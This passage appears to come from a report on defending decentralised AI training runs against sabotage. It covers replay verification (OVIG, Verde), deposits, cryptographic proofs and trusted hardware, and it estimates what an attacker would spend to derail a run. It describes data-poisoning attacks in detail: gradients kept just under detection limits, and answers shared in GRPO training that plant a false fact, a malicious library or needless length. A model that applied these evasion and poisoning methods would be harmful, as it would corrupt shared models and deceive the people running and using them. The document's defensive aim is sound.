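To set the limit, someone trains honestly for a short stretch before the job begins, then replays that stretch on different GPUs. Su and colleagues used ten types, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. They recorded the largest honest difference for each parameter, then took fixed percentiles of those differences, from the 1st to the 100th. They did this for absolute and relative differences and tripled the results as a safety margin. An interval passes only if its differences stay within the limit at every percentile. A single distance, like the one in Proof-of-Learning, can hide a few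 large errors among millions of tiny ones.

Replaying the work leaves an attacker much less room than a robust aggregation rule does. Krum and the median have to tolerate differences between honest gradients because contributors use different batches, but a replay uses the same batch and has to tolerate only rounding differences.

### Five attacks on OVIG

Su and colleagues tested five kinds of dishonest training.

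| Attack | What the provider did |
|---|---|
| Dropped work | Used nine of the ten parts of a batch |
| Stale update | Reused a gradient from an earlier step |
| Lower precision | Calculated with 16 bits and reported the result as 32-bit |
| Altered data | Changed one token of a text, or a tenth of an image |
| Targeted manipulation | Added a gradient that favoured chosen wrong answers, kept small enough to pass |

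The first four tests used two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. In each, 200 of 1,000 intervals were dishonest. OVIG rejected all of those and none of the honest ones. With a stride of 1, the differences in dishonest intervals were typically between 700 and 2.4 million times the limit.

In the fifth test, the attacker knew the limit and stayed within it. They tried to flip 100 predictions that the model had got right by a narrow margin. With no checks, they flipped 86 of them in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Under OVIG, they could add only about a millionth of the harmful gradient and flipped none. When Su and colleagues replaced OVIG's limit with a distance like Proof-of-Learning's and set the stride to 2,000, every attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded.

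False rejections were rare. When the training settings stayed the same, OVIG rejected at most 0.43 percent of honest steps, even without the safety factor of three. When the limit was calibrated on other data, hardware or settings, OVIG rejected at most 1.1 percent with the safety factor. The highest rate occurred when the limit was calibrated on mathematical text and the job used general instructions.

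For a million-step job that trains 25 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, the checks add an estimated 14.3 percent to the computation if a committee of five audits 5 percent of the run with a stride of 2,000. The estimate leaves out the one-off calibration. Each member replays every selected interval, so the five together repeat a quarter of the run's steps and may add more than 14.3 percent in total machine time. The long stride mainly saves storage. The provider keeps 46 gigabytes of saved states, compared with 91 terabytes if it saved every step. Su and colleagues estimate that Srivastava and colleagues' rounding records would take more than 1,000 times as much space as OVIG's saved states.

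These results cover only intervals that the committee opened. If the committee audits 5 percent of intervals, a provider who spoils one has a 95 percent chance of escaping detection, and a provider who spoils ten has about a 60 percent chance.

Organisers of an open run could adapt the method. A round of Covenant-72B would make a natural interval, since all contributors start from the same model and take 30 steps. But the organisers would have to audit during the run, whereas OVIG's audit begins only after the provider has finished. Contributors may also carry optimiser state (running averages that shape each step) from one round to the next, and Su and colleagues exclude attacks on that state. They also haven't tested pretraining or a run with several contributors.

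### When honesty pays

The deposit has to deter cheating in the intervals nobody checks. Su and colleagues assume that participants are economically rational and choose whatever earns them the most on average. An honest provider then expects to earn

(1 − η)R − C − ηL

where R is the payment for the job, C the cost of doing it, L the penalty taken from the deposit and η the chance of a false rejection. A dishonest provider expects

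(1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

Here p is the chance of detection, C′ the cost of the dishonest work and V any private gain from getting it accepted. Honesty pays better if

(p − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose in payments and penalties. The right side is the work they save plus their expected private gain.

Suppose a job pays $10 and costs $8 to do honestly, while faking it costs nothing. The penalty is $200, the chance of detection is 10 percent, and the chance of false rejection is 0.5 percent. For someone with no private gain, the left side is 0.095 × 210, or about $20, and the right side is $8, so honest work is more profitable than faking it.

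The formula multiplies V by (1 − p) because a provider gains nothing if the customer rejects the work. That is reasonable for a backdoor in a product. But suppose a shared run applies each update at once and checks it later. A saboteur who gains W from the damage then keeps that gain even if a validator catches them afterwards, and the condition becomes

(p − η)(R + L) > (C − C′) + W

In the example, sabotage pays once W exceeds about $12 per false update. A larger deposit raises that threshold, but a large enough W still makes sabotage rational. The saboteur's gain comes from outside the system, and the organisers cannot know how large it is. Deposits can therefore deter people who cheat to save work, but they only make sabotage more expensive. Long's emergency measure uses this loophole.

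Organisers can't raise that price freely either, because honest contributors sometimes lose their deposits too. In the example, an honest job earns 95 cents on average after false rejections. If the penalty were above $390, honest contributors would lose money on average, and the organisers would have to pay them more or wrongly reject fewer jobs. Large deposits also keep out people who have good hardware but little cash.

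### Checking before an update counts

If validators catch false work before it enters the model, the saboteur gains only from the updates that validators miss. The original formula then applies, with V as the gain from sabotage. The table uses the same payment, costs and penalty as before, and shows the amount that the gain per false update must exceed for sabotage to be profitable.

| Chance of detection | Checked after use | Checked before use |
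|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12 | $13 |
| 50% | $96 | $192 |
| 90% | $180 | $1,800 |
| 99% | $199 | $19,900 |

The timing of checks hardly matters when they are rare, but it matters more than the size of the deposit when they are nearly complete. Even if detection were certain, checking updates after they were applied would leave sabotage profitable for anyone who stood to gain more than $201. Checking them first would make sabotage unprofitable whatever the potential gain, because no false update would get through.

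Late detection also leaves the organisers with a damaged model. They can keep training and hope it recovers, as in BTARD, or return to a checkpoint and lose the honest work done since. If the check took three rounds in a run with 17 contributors, a rollback would discard about 50 honest updates because of a single false update.

Replaying all the work before applying each update would double the hardware needed, though. A validator with the same machines as a Covenant-72B contributor would also need about 20 minutes to replay a 20-minute round, so the run would have to wait for the results or apply each update a round late.

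A test that takes less computation can replace the replay, as in Gauntlet and Teutonic, which measure whether a change lowers the loss. *PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025) combines such a test with deposits. One randomly chosen contributor trains the model, and the others check that a compressed copy has a lower loss on random data and that a random piece of the full model matches the copy. The network accepts the update only if the holders of two thirds of the deposited money approve; otherwise the contributor loses part of their deposit. In the paper's example, this could take 20 hours. The voting rule also creates a new way to stop a run, because anyone with slightly more than a third of the deposits could block every update by withholding approval. Honest contributors would then lose money.

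Saboteurs could also swamp the validators with worthless submissions. Deposits work better against this because the only harm is the validators' wasted time, which organisers can charge for. OVIG sets the penalty at least as high as the committee's fee.

### Stronger checks and what they cost

OVIG needs an honest majority on its committee. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, needs only one honest provider per job. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers and compares hashes of their results. If the hashes differ, a referee finds the first checkpoint at which the providers disagree. The providers rerun the stretch leading up to that checkpoint with more frequent checkpoints until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step. The referee then compares hashes of each operation within the step and recomputes only the first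 one that differs. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

If all the providers on a job collude to return the same false result, it is accepted. With random assignment, an attacker who owns a fifth of a large pool of machines would hold both places on a two-provider job 4 percent of the time, and all three places on a three-provider job 0.8 percent of the time. Comparing the hashes shows any disagreement immediately, so an open run could do this before using the update.

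Replaying the work at least doubles the computation. Gensyn also has to fix the order of additions so that honest participants' hashes match, which made training a 1-billion-parameter model 67 percent slower on an Nvidia A100 and 374 percent slower on an older T4. In 2025 this worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, so it wasn't ready for contributors with eight GPUs each.

A cryptographic proof that the contributor followed the procedure would remove the need for an honest provider. This is the near-perfect verification Long had in mind, but producing the proofs is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the parameters, one step of a 72-billion-parameter model would take 73 days to prove.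 *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second for a different network of the same size, which would scale to about two hours for the larger model. Language-model batches are also much larger than the ones in these tests.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove because it can change far fewer parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports average proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step.

In Liang and colleagues' own method, the trainer commits to a model, the auditor picks some text and the trainer proves the model's loss on that text. Liang and colleagues add up timings of the main operations to estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The proof doesn't cover the training that produced the weights, but an organiser worried about derailment mostly needs to know whether the model still works. Gauntlet's validator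 already checks this by running the model. A proof might be more useful for showing everyone else that the validator scored the updates fairly.

Trusted hardware is much faster. The processor runs the training program in an encrypted area that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and signs a statement of which program it loaded. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this slowed training by 10 to 13 percent on eight B200s, the hardware that Covenant-72B's organisers expected of each contributor. Both work for the company Confidential.ai, and they didn't test whether the protection holds. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU destroys the guarantee. In an open run, a saboteur could own the GPU and take as long as they liked to extract the key.

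| Method | What the run has to trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| OVIG | a committee with an honest majority | 14.3% at a 5% audit |
| Verde | one honest provider per job | at least double, plus 67% or more per provider |
| Kaizen | the cryptography | 882 seconds per step for 10 million parameters |
| Trusted hardware | the chip and its signing key | 10 to 13% |

### Runs in which contributors share text

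Some decentralised runs don't exchange gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program scores the answers and the model learns to prefer the better ones. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, study a version called GRPO, in which contributors can share their answers as plain text and each one updates their own copy of the model. The model learns from each answer in proportion to

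(reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

where the group is the set of answers to the same question. Gibberish earns no reward, so sending it is a poor way to spoil the model. But the program usually checks only the format and the final answer, and the resulting score applies to every word. An attacker can put something harmful in the working of a correct answer, and the other models will learn it along with the rest.

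The main tests used four models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one of them malicious. Within 40 rounds, the attacker got the honest models to insert a meaningless phrase in nearly all their answers. Another attack taught them that 2 and 2 make 5, with about 90 percent success. A third got them to load the attacker's software library in more than half of their programs.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first is a form of replay that takes little compute. Each contributor runs the received text through their own copy of the model and rejects it if any token was not among the 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the inserted phrase and the malicious library but not the false arithmetic, because "5" is a plausible enough token after "2 + 2 =". The second defence uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters as a judge. It stopped the first two attacks, and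 the honest models unlearned the false arithmetic after about 50 rounds. In a separate test, however, the judge rejected a quarter of good, honest answers.

Neither defence stopped an attack that made the answers needlessly long. The attacker asked the shared model each question 80 times and submitted the longest answer that earned the highest reward. The checks had nothing to reject, because every token was plausible and the reasoning was sound. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length. Blagoev and colleagues describe the harm as a higher cost of running the finished model, but longer answers would also slow training, because contributors generate new ones in every round. The model would still learn, so the attack would delay a run and make it more expensive rather than derail it.

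They suggest a maximum length for each type of task, though a strict limit could cut off honest answers to hard questions. Exact replay might work better. If all contributors ran the same model with arithmetic like Gensyn's and public random seeds, anyone could regenerate an answer word for word, so an attacker could no longer pick the longest of 80 answers.

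## What derailing a run of Covenant-72B's size would cost

Deposits and checks make sabotage cost money, but Long never estimated how much. Covenant-72B is a good basis for a rough estimate because Lidin and colleagues published its hardware, round length and number of contributors. The run is over, so the estimate is for a hypothetical run of the same size, and only the orders of magnitude matter.

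### The model and its assumptions

The attacker's cost is

computation needed to get in and stay in + entry fees + lost deposits − rewards earned while behaving

The honest side's loss is

(hours of work lost since the last clean checkpoint + hours of delay) × hourly spending + cost of checking

Computation is the easiest cost to estimate. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $7.99 an hour for one B200 in November 2026. At $8 an hour, renting the 160 GPUs of 20 contributors costs $30,720 a day. A run of 6,190 rounds takes 91 days, so the total is about $2.8 million.

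Prices vary and have been rising. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the GPU market, gives figures from two other indexes. One rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months and the other from $5.52 to $6.62, so the daily bill could be from $25,000 to $34,000. At an illustrative $4, which is close to the price of interruptible machines, it would be about $15,400. Sarı found such machines to be about 46 percent cheaper for the newest GPUs as a group. The attacker and the honest side pay the same market price, so a change in it hardly affects how their bills compare.

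The other assumptions are partly guesses.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Honest contributors | 20, with eight B200s each | Covenant-72B's limit per round and minimum hardware |
| GPU price | $8 an hour for everyone | Sarı's median, rounded |
| Length of a round | 21 minutes, or 68 rounds a day | Covenant-72B |
| Fee for a new account | $1,000 | invented |
| Deposit | $1,000 per account, only with near-complete checks | invented |
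| Full checkpoint | once a day | invented |
| Time to notice a crash and restart | six hours | invented |

The cost model leaves out wages, any fall in token prices and contributors' losses from finishing late. It also assumes that contributors keep paying for their GPUs while the run is down.

### Rollback turns destruction into delay

If a false update ruins the model and the damage is obvious in the loss, the organisers go back to the last clean checkpoint and continue from there. With daily checkpoints, the crash comes on average 12 hours after the last one. Adding six hours for the restart gives 18 hours of lost time, or about $23,000 on a $2.8 million run.

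| Full checkpoint | Average time lost per crash | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 90 hours | $115,000 |
| Daily | 18 hours | $23,000 |
| Hourly | 6.5 hours | $8,300 |
| Every round | 6.2 hours | $7,900 |

Going from weekly to daily checkpoints saves a lot of time. Checkpointing more often than hourly saves little more, because the restart already takes up nearly all of the lost time.

Frequent checkpoints needn't take much storage. In Templar-1B, the organisers could save the full model only occasionally and keep the combined update from each round. Lidin and colleagues designed this so that contributors who had fallen behind could catch up by loading an old checkpoint and applying the later updates in order, which takes far less work than training. Organisers could use the same record to rebuild the model as it stood just before an attack. A full 32-bit copy of a 72-billion-parameter model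 takes 288 gigabytes. At Covenant-72B's compression ratio, one contributor's update takes about 2 gigabytes, and a round of 17 updates takes about 33.

Each Covenant-72B contributor kept a private buffer of changes that had been too small to send, and added them to later updates. Rolling back the shared model would leave changes from the damaged rounds in these buffers. They fade by 5 percent per round, so without any other correction they would take about 45 rounds, or 16 hours, to shrink to a tenth of their size. Contributors could empty their buffers instead, but they would lose some good changes too.

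To stop a run for good, the attacker has to crash it repeatedly. If the organisers have only daily checkpoints, one crash a day can be enough, provided it always comes before the next save. If they can restore any round, the run keeps the progress it makes between crashes. With one crash a day, it then loses six hours in every 24, finishes in 121 days instead of 91, and costs about $930,000 more. To hold the run to a tenth of its normal speed, the attacker would have to crash it every 6 hours and 40 minutes, or every 67 minutes if the organisers could restart in one hour.

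To succeed that many times, the attacker needs either a method that doesn't reveal which account is responsible or a steady supply of new accounts to replace the banned ones.

### The price of a share

If attackers must do as much computation per account as honest contributors, an attacker's share of *s* costs

s / (1 − s) × honest spending

The attacker adds to the total, so a 20 percent share takes only a quarter of the honest computation.

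| Attacker's accounts, alongside 20 honest ones | Share | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | $1,500 |
| 5 | 20% | $7,700 |
| 10 | 33% | $15,400 |
| 20 | 50% | $30,700 |

A rich attacker could easily afford these sums but still have trouble getting the hardware. On 5 November, Sarı could confirm that B200s were available in only 15 percent of listings, although this is a count of adverts and a poor guide to how many chips were free. Someone who already owns a data centre doesn't have this problem. Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites have the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. By Rahman's conversion, the 160 B200s are equivalent to about 360 H100s, so the owner of such a site could match the whole honest network with about 0.1 percent of the site's computing power.

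Research on federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model on their owners' private data, is more reassuring about small shares of attackers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that many earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large numbers of attackers. They considered about 0.1 percent a realistic upper limit for a large phone network. At such levels, simple defences like limiting the length of each update kept the damage small.

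The conclusion about simple defences may well carry over, since Covenant-72B also limited the length of updates. The conclusion about shares doesn't, because with 20 honest contributors a single false account has a share of 4.8 percent, nearly 50 times the limit for phones. That account can also take part in every round, whereas a phone network typically draws a small sample of its users each time and seldom picks any given phone. The run would need about 1,000 contributors and $1.5 million worth of computation a day to bring one account's share down to 0.1 percent.

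However, an account in a run like this can cost much more to maintain than a hijacked phone if the defence makes the attacker do real work.

### Plain averaging

Under plain averaging, the attacker only has to open one account and make up an update, which takes almost no computation. The $1,000 fee is nearly the whole cost, and the honest side loses $23,000. If the organisers ban the account after every crash and change nothing else, the attacker could keep the run from making progress with about four new accounts a day, spending $4,000 a day to waste $31,000.

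A sensible organiser would not tolerate such attacks for long, so the estimate is most useful as the cost of a first, unexpected one, before anyone has changed the rules.

### Robust aggregation

A rule such as the median or centred clipping stops an attacker with one account from controlling the result. To overcome it, the attacker needs about half of the updates, or 20 accounts. But the rule uses only the updates themselves, so it also accepts updates from accounts with no hardware behind them. Unless something else ties accounts to computation, the attack costs 20 entry fees, or $20,000. Repeating it four times a day costs $80,000 a day.

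An attacker with fewer accounts can still slow the run. Five false accounts cost $5,000 and give the attacker a 20 percent share. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives a guarantee for momentum with a robust rule, under which a run with this share may need up to six times as many rounds. In that worst case, the cost of the run would rise from $2.8 million to about $17 million. The true cost is probably much lower, since centred clipping with momentum lost very little accuracy in the paper's tests, but those tests used image networks and a language model could behave differently.

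The fee matters more than the choice of rule here. At $10 per account, the attacker could buy half of the updates for $200.

### Random checks with probation

Probation makes the attacker pay for hardware. Suppose each account has a 10 percent chance of an honest check in any round, and newcomers need 20 approvals before their updates count, as in BTARD. Each newcomer would then have to work honestly for about 200 rounds, or just under three days. For 20 accounts, this takes about $90,000 of computation, and entry fees bring the total to $110,000. Interruptible GPUs would be cheaper but risky, because BTARD bans a newcomer who misses a single round.

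The attackers then have half of the updates, but they can't keep them. On average, the checks catch two of the 20 after the first bad round, which leaves the attackers in the minority. The attack may cause one crash and cost the honest side $23,000, about a fifth of what the attacker spent. (In BTARD itself, mutual removals would make even a brief majority fatal.)

Controlling half of the updates permanently would be far more expensive. An account is on probation for about 200 rounds for every ten in which it attacks, so keeping 20 accounts attacking at all times would require another 400 on probation. The hardware would cost 21 times what the honest side spends, or $645,000 a day. New accounts would add about $136,000 in fees. BTARD's limit of one newcomer for every two full members would prevent this, since a run with 20 honest members would admit only ten newcomers at a time.

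But an attacker could exploit that limit by filling the places on probation and keeping honest newcomers out. Covenant-72B had at least 70 accounts over three months for an average of 17 places, and a run with that much turnover would shrink if nobody could replace the people who left.

Rewards can undo much of the protection. If the organisers pay newcomers enough to cover their costs, the attacker gets the $90,000 back and the attack costs only $20,000 in fees. Runs that choose contributors by their record, as Gauntlet does, are vulnerable to this because they use newcomers' good work and pay for it. The organisers could withhold payment during probation, but then an honest newcomer would do about $4,500 worth of unpaid work. A deposit refunded when contributors leave would put off fewer people, at least among those who have the cash.

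The checks take about a tenth of the honest side's computation, or $3,100 a day. Over the whole run that comes to $280,000, as much as 12 crashes would cost. Organisers who expect no attack may therefore prefer to skip the checks.

### Near-complete verification

Suppose validators replay every update before the run uses it and catch 99 percent of the false ones. Each account they catch loses its entry fee and deposit, $2,000 in all. The attacker needs about 100 attempts, or roughly $200,000, to get one false update through. A limit on the length of updates keeps that update from doing much harm.

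Attacking with many accounts at once doesn't help much. With 20 accounts, there is only an 18 percent chance that at least one false update gets through in a given round. To fill half of the places, the attacker would need about 2,000 accounts in the same round, which would cost $4 million. If the attacker used that many accounts to overload the validators instead, the deposits would easily cover the roughly $23 cost of each replay, but the organisers would still have to find machines to run the replays.

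Replaying everything doubles the computation, which costs the honest side an extra $31,000 a day, or $2.8 million over the run. The same money would cover recovery from about 120 crashes. Random checks are probably better value unless the organisers expect a very determined opponent.

| Defence | Attacker's cost for one crash | Attacker's cost for a lasting halt | Honest side's cost for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
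| Plain averaging | $1,000 | $4,000 a day | none |
| Robust aggregation | $20,000 | $80,000 a day | almost none |
| Random checks with probation | $110,000 before rewards | about $800,000 a day, if the run admits enough newcomers | $3,100 a day |
| Near-complete verification | $200,000 for one false update, probably without a crash | out of reach with false updates alone | $31,000 a day |

The first two rows are the invented fee multiplied by the number of accounts. The third is more reliable because it depends mostly on GPU prices, although organisers would also have to choose the rate of checking and the length of probation.

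### When slow damage costs more than a crash

A crash is at least obvious. An attacker could instead waste part of the run's progress every day and hope that nobody notices. If the attack wastes a fraction *w* of the work for *D* days, the honest side loses

w × D × daily spending

With daily checkpoints, a crash loses three quarters of a day's work. The slow attack therefore does more damage once *w* × *D*, the days of work it wastes, is greater than 0.75. If no check caught them, one contributor in 17 who always reversed their update would waste about 12 percent of the work and do more damage than a crash after a little more than six days. An attack that wasted 45 percent, roughly what the undetected sign flips may have wasted in SENTINEL's test run, would pass that point in less than two days.

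Over 91 days, the 12 percent attack would cost the honest side about $330,000. The attacker would pay at most $140,000 for one contributor's hardware, and less if they earned rewards from the run.

Organisers have no unattacked copy of their run to compare it with, so they can't easily measure *w*. Unattacked runs slow down too, as Covenant-72B did before its organisers cut the learning rate. If sabotage had caused the slowdown, they might still have tried that first.

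Rollback is also of little use against slow damage. If the organisers discover the 12 percent attack after ten days, they lose 1.2 days of work by banning the attacker and training on, but all ten by going back to a checkpoint from before the attack. Going back makes sense only if the damage would otherwise last, as it did in El Mhamdi and colleagues' test of Krum. Some old checkpoints are worth keeping for such cases, and storing one for each week of the run would take less than 4 terabytes.

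An attack costs the most if it is discovered only after the run has ended. If the finished model is too poor to use and nobody can tell when the damage began, the organisers may have to write off the full $2.8 million.

### Larger runs

The next table scales the estimate up, assuming that larger runs also take 91 days and use their hardware equally well.

| Operations | Honest spending per day | 20% share per day | Whole honest run |
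|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 × 10²³ | $31,000 | $7,700 | $2.8 million |
| 10²⁵ | $640,000 | $160,000 | $58 million |
| 10²⁶ | $6.4 million | $1.6 million | $580 million |

Most vandals couldn't afford a 20 percent share of a larger run, but an attacker who could would still pay a quarter of what the honest side pays. Epoch AI thinks today's largest decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. If the 160-GPU network grew that much, a 20 percent share would cost between $230,000 and $23 million a day. Only states and the largest companies could afford the upper end of that range for long.

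Costs that don't depend on computation don't grow this way. Under plain averaging, an attacker with one account can still ruin a run of 10²⁶ operations for $1,000, while an 18-hour setback costs honest participants $4.8 million. Organisers of large runs therefore have much more reason to tie each participant's influence to real work.

With 40 contributors instead of 20 and a model of the same size, the run would finish in about 46 days if the extra machines were fully efficient. A 20 percent share would cost twice as much per day for half as long, so holding it for the whole run would still cost $700,000. But the attacker would have less time to get through probation and come back after a ban. Each hour of downtime would also cost the honest side twice as much.

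### Attackers who profit from failure

Whether anyone would pay these prices depends on what they would gain. Kroll, Davey and Felten (2013), in *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining*, considered an attacker who wants to destroy Bitcoin for reasons outside the Bitcoin economy, such as a government enforcing its laws or an investor who has bet against the currency. They called this a Goldfinger attack, after the James Bond villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive to raise the value of his own. Long's outsiders, who would derail a run because they think it dangerous, would be attackers of this kind.

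Such an attacker's private gain in OVIG's payoff condition can grow with how much they fear the model or how much they have bet against it. If a failed run lowered a token's price by 15 percent, as Covenant AI's exit did to Bittensor's, a bet of about $730,000 against the token would cover the attack's $110,000 cost. It is far from clear, though, that one failed run would lower the price that much.

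In *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018), Eric Budish worked out what it takes to deter an attacker through computation alone. Honest miners spend about as much on mining as they earn from it, so their pay also determines what it costs to outdo them. To keep the network safe, their regular pay has to be large compared with the one-off gain from an attack. For a training run of Covenant-72B's size, matching the honest computation for three days costs about $92,000. To deter someone who would gain $10 million from such an attack, the honest network would have to be more than 100 times larger, and its contributors would have to pay for the extra computation every day, even if the model didn't need it.

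Attacking a training run differs from attacking Bitcoin in several ways, some of which favour the attacker. Anyone can check a Bitcoin block with very little computation, so the network rejects invalid blocks, and a reliable attack takes more than half of the network's computing power. A single account can make a training run fail if its checks are weak. Bitcoin miners also use specialised chips that are worth little for anything else. Budish points out that an attack which destroyed confidence in the currency would also destroy the value of the attacker's chips, making the attack much more expensive. B200s keep their value when a training run fails, and an attacker who rents them loses only the rent.

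Two other differences from Bitcoin help the honest participants. In the usual attack on Bitcoin, the attacker spends coins, receives the goods and then rewrites the record to erase the payment. Participants in a training run can undo recent history to repair the damage, by restoring earlier parameters, because nobody outside the run has yet relied on the latest ones. The run also needs to stay secure for only three months, whereas Bitcoin must stay secure for as long as people use it.

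The organisers of a run can also restrict who takes part. After the first crash, they could resume from the last checkpoint with only the 20 contributors they already trusted. An attacker could then no longer get in just by paying for GPUs.
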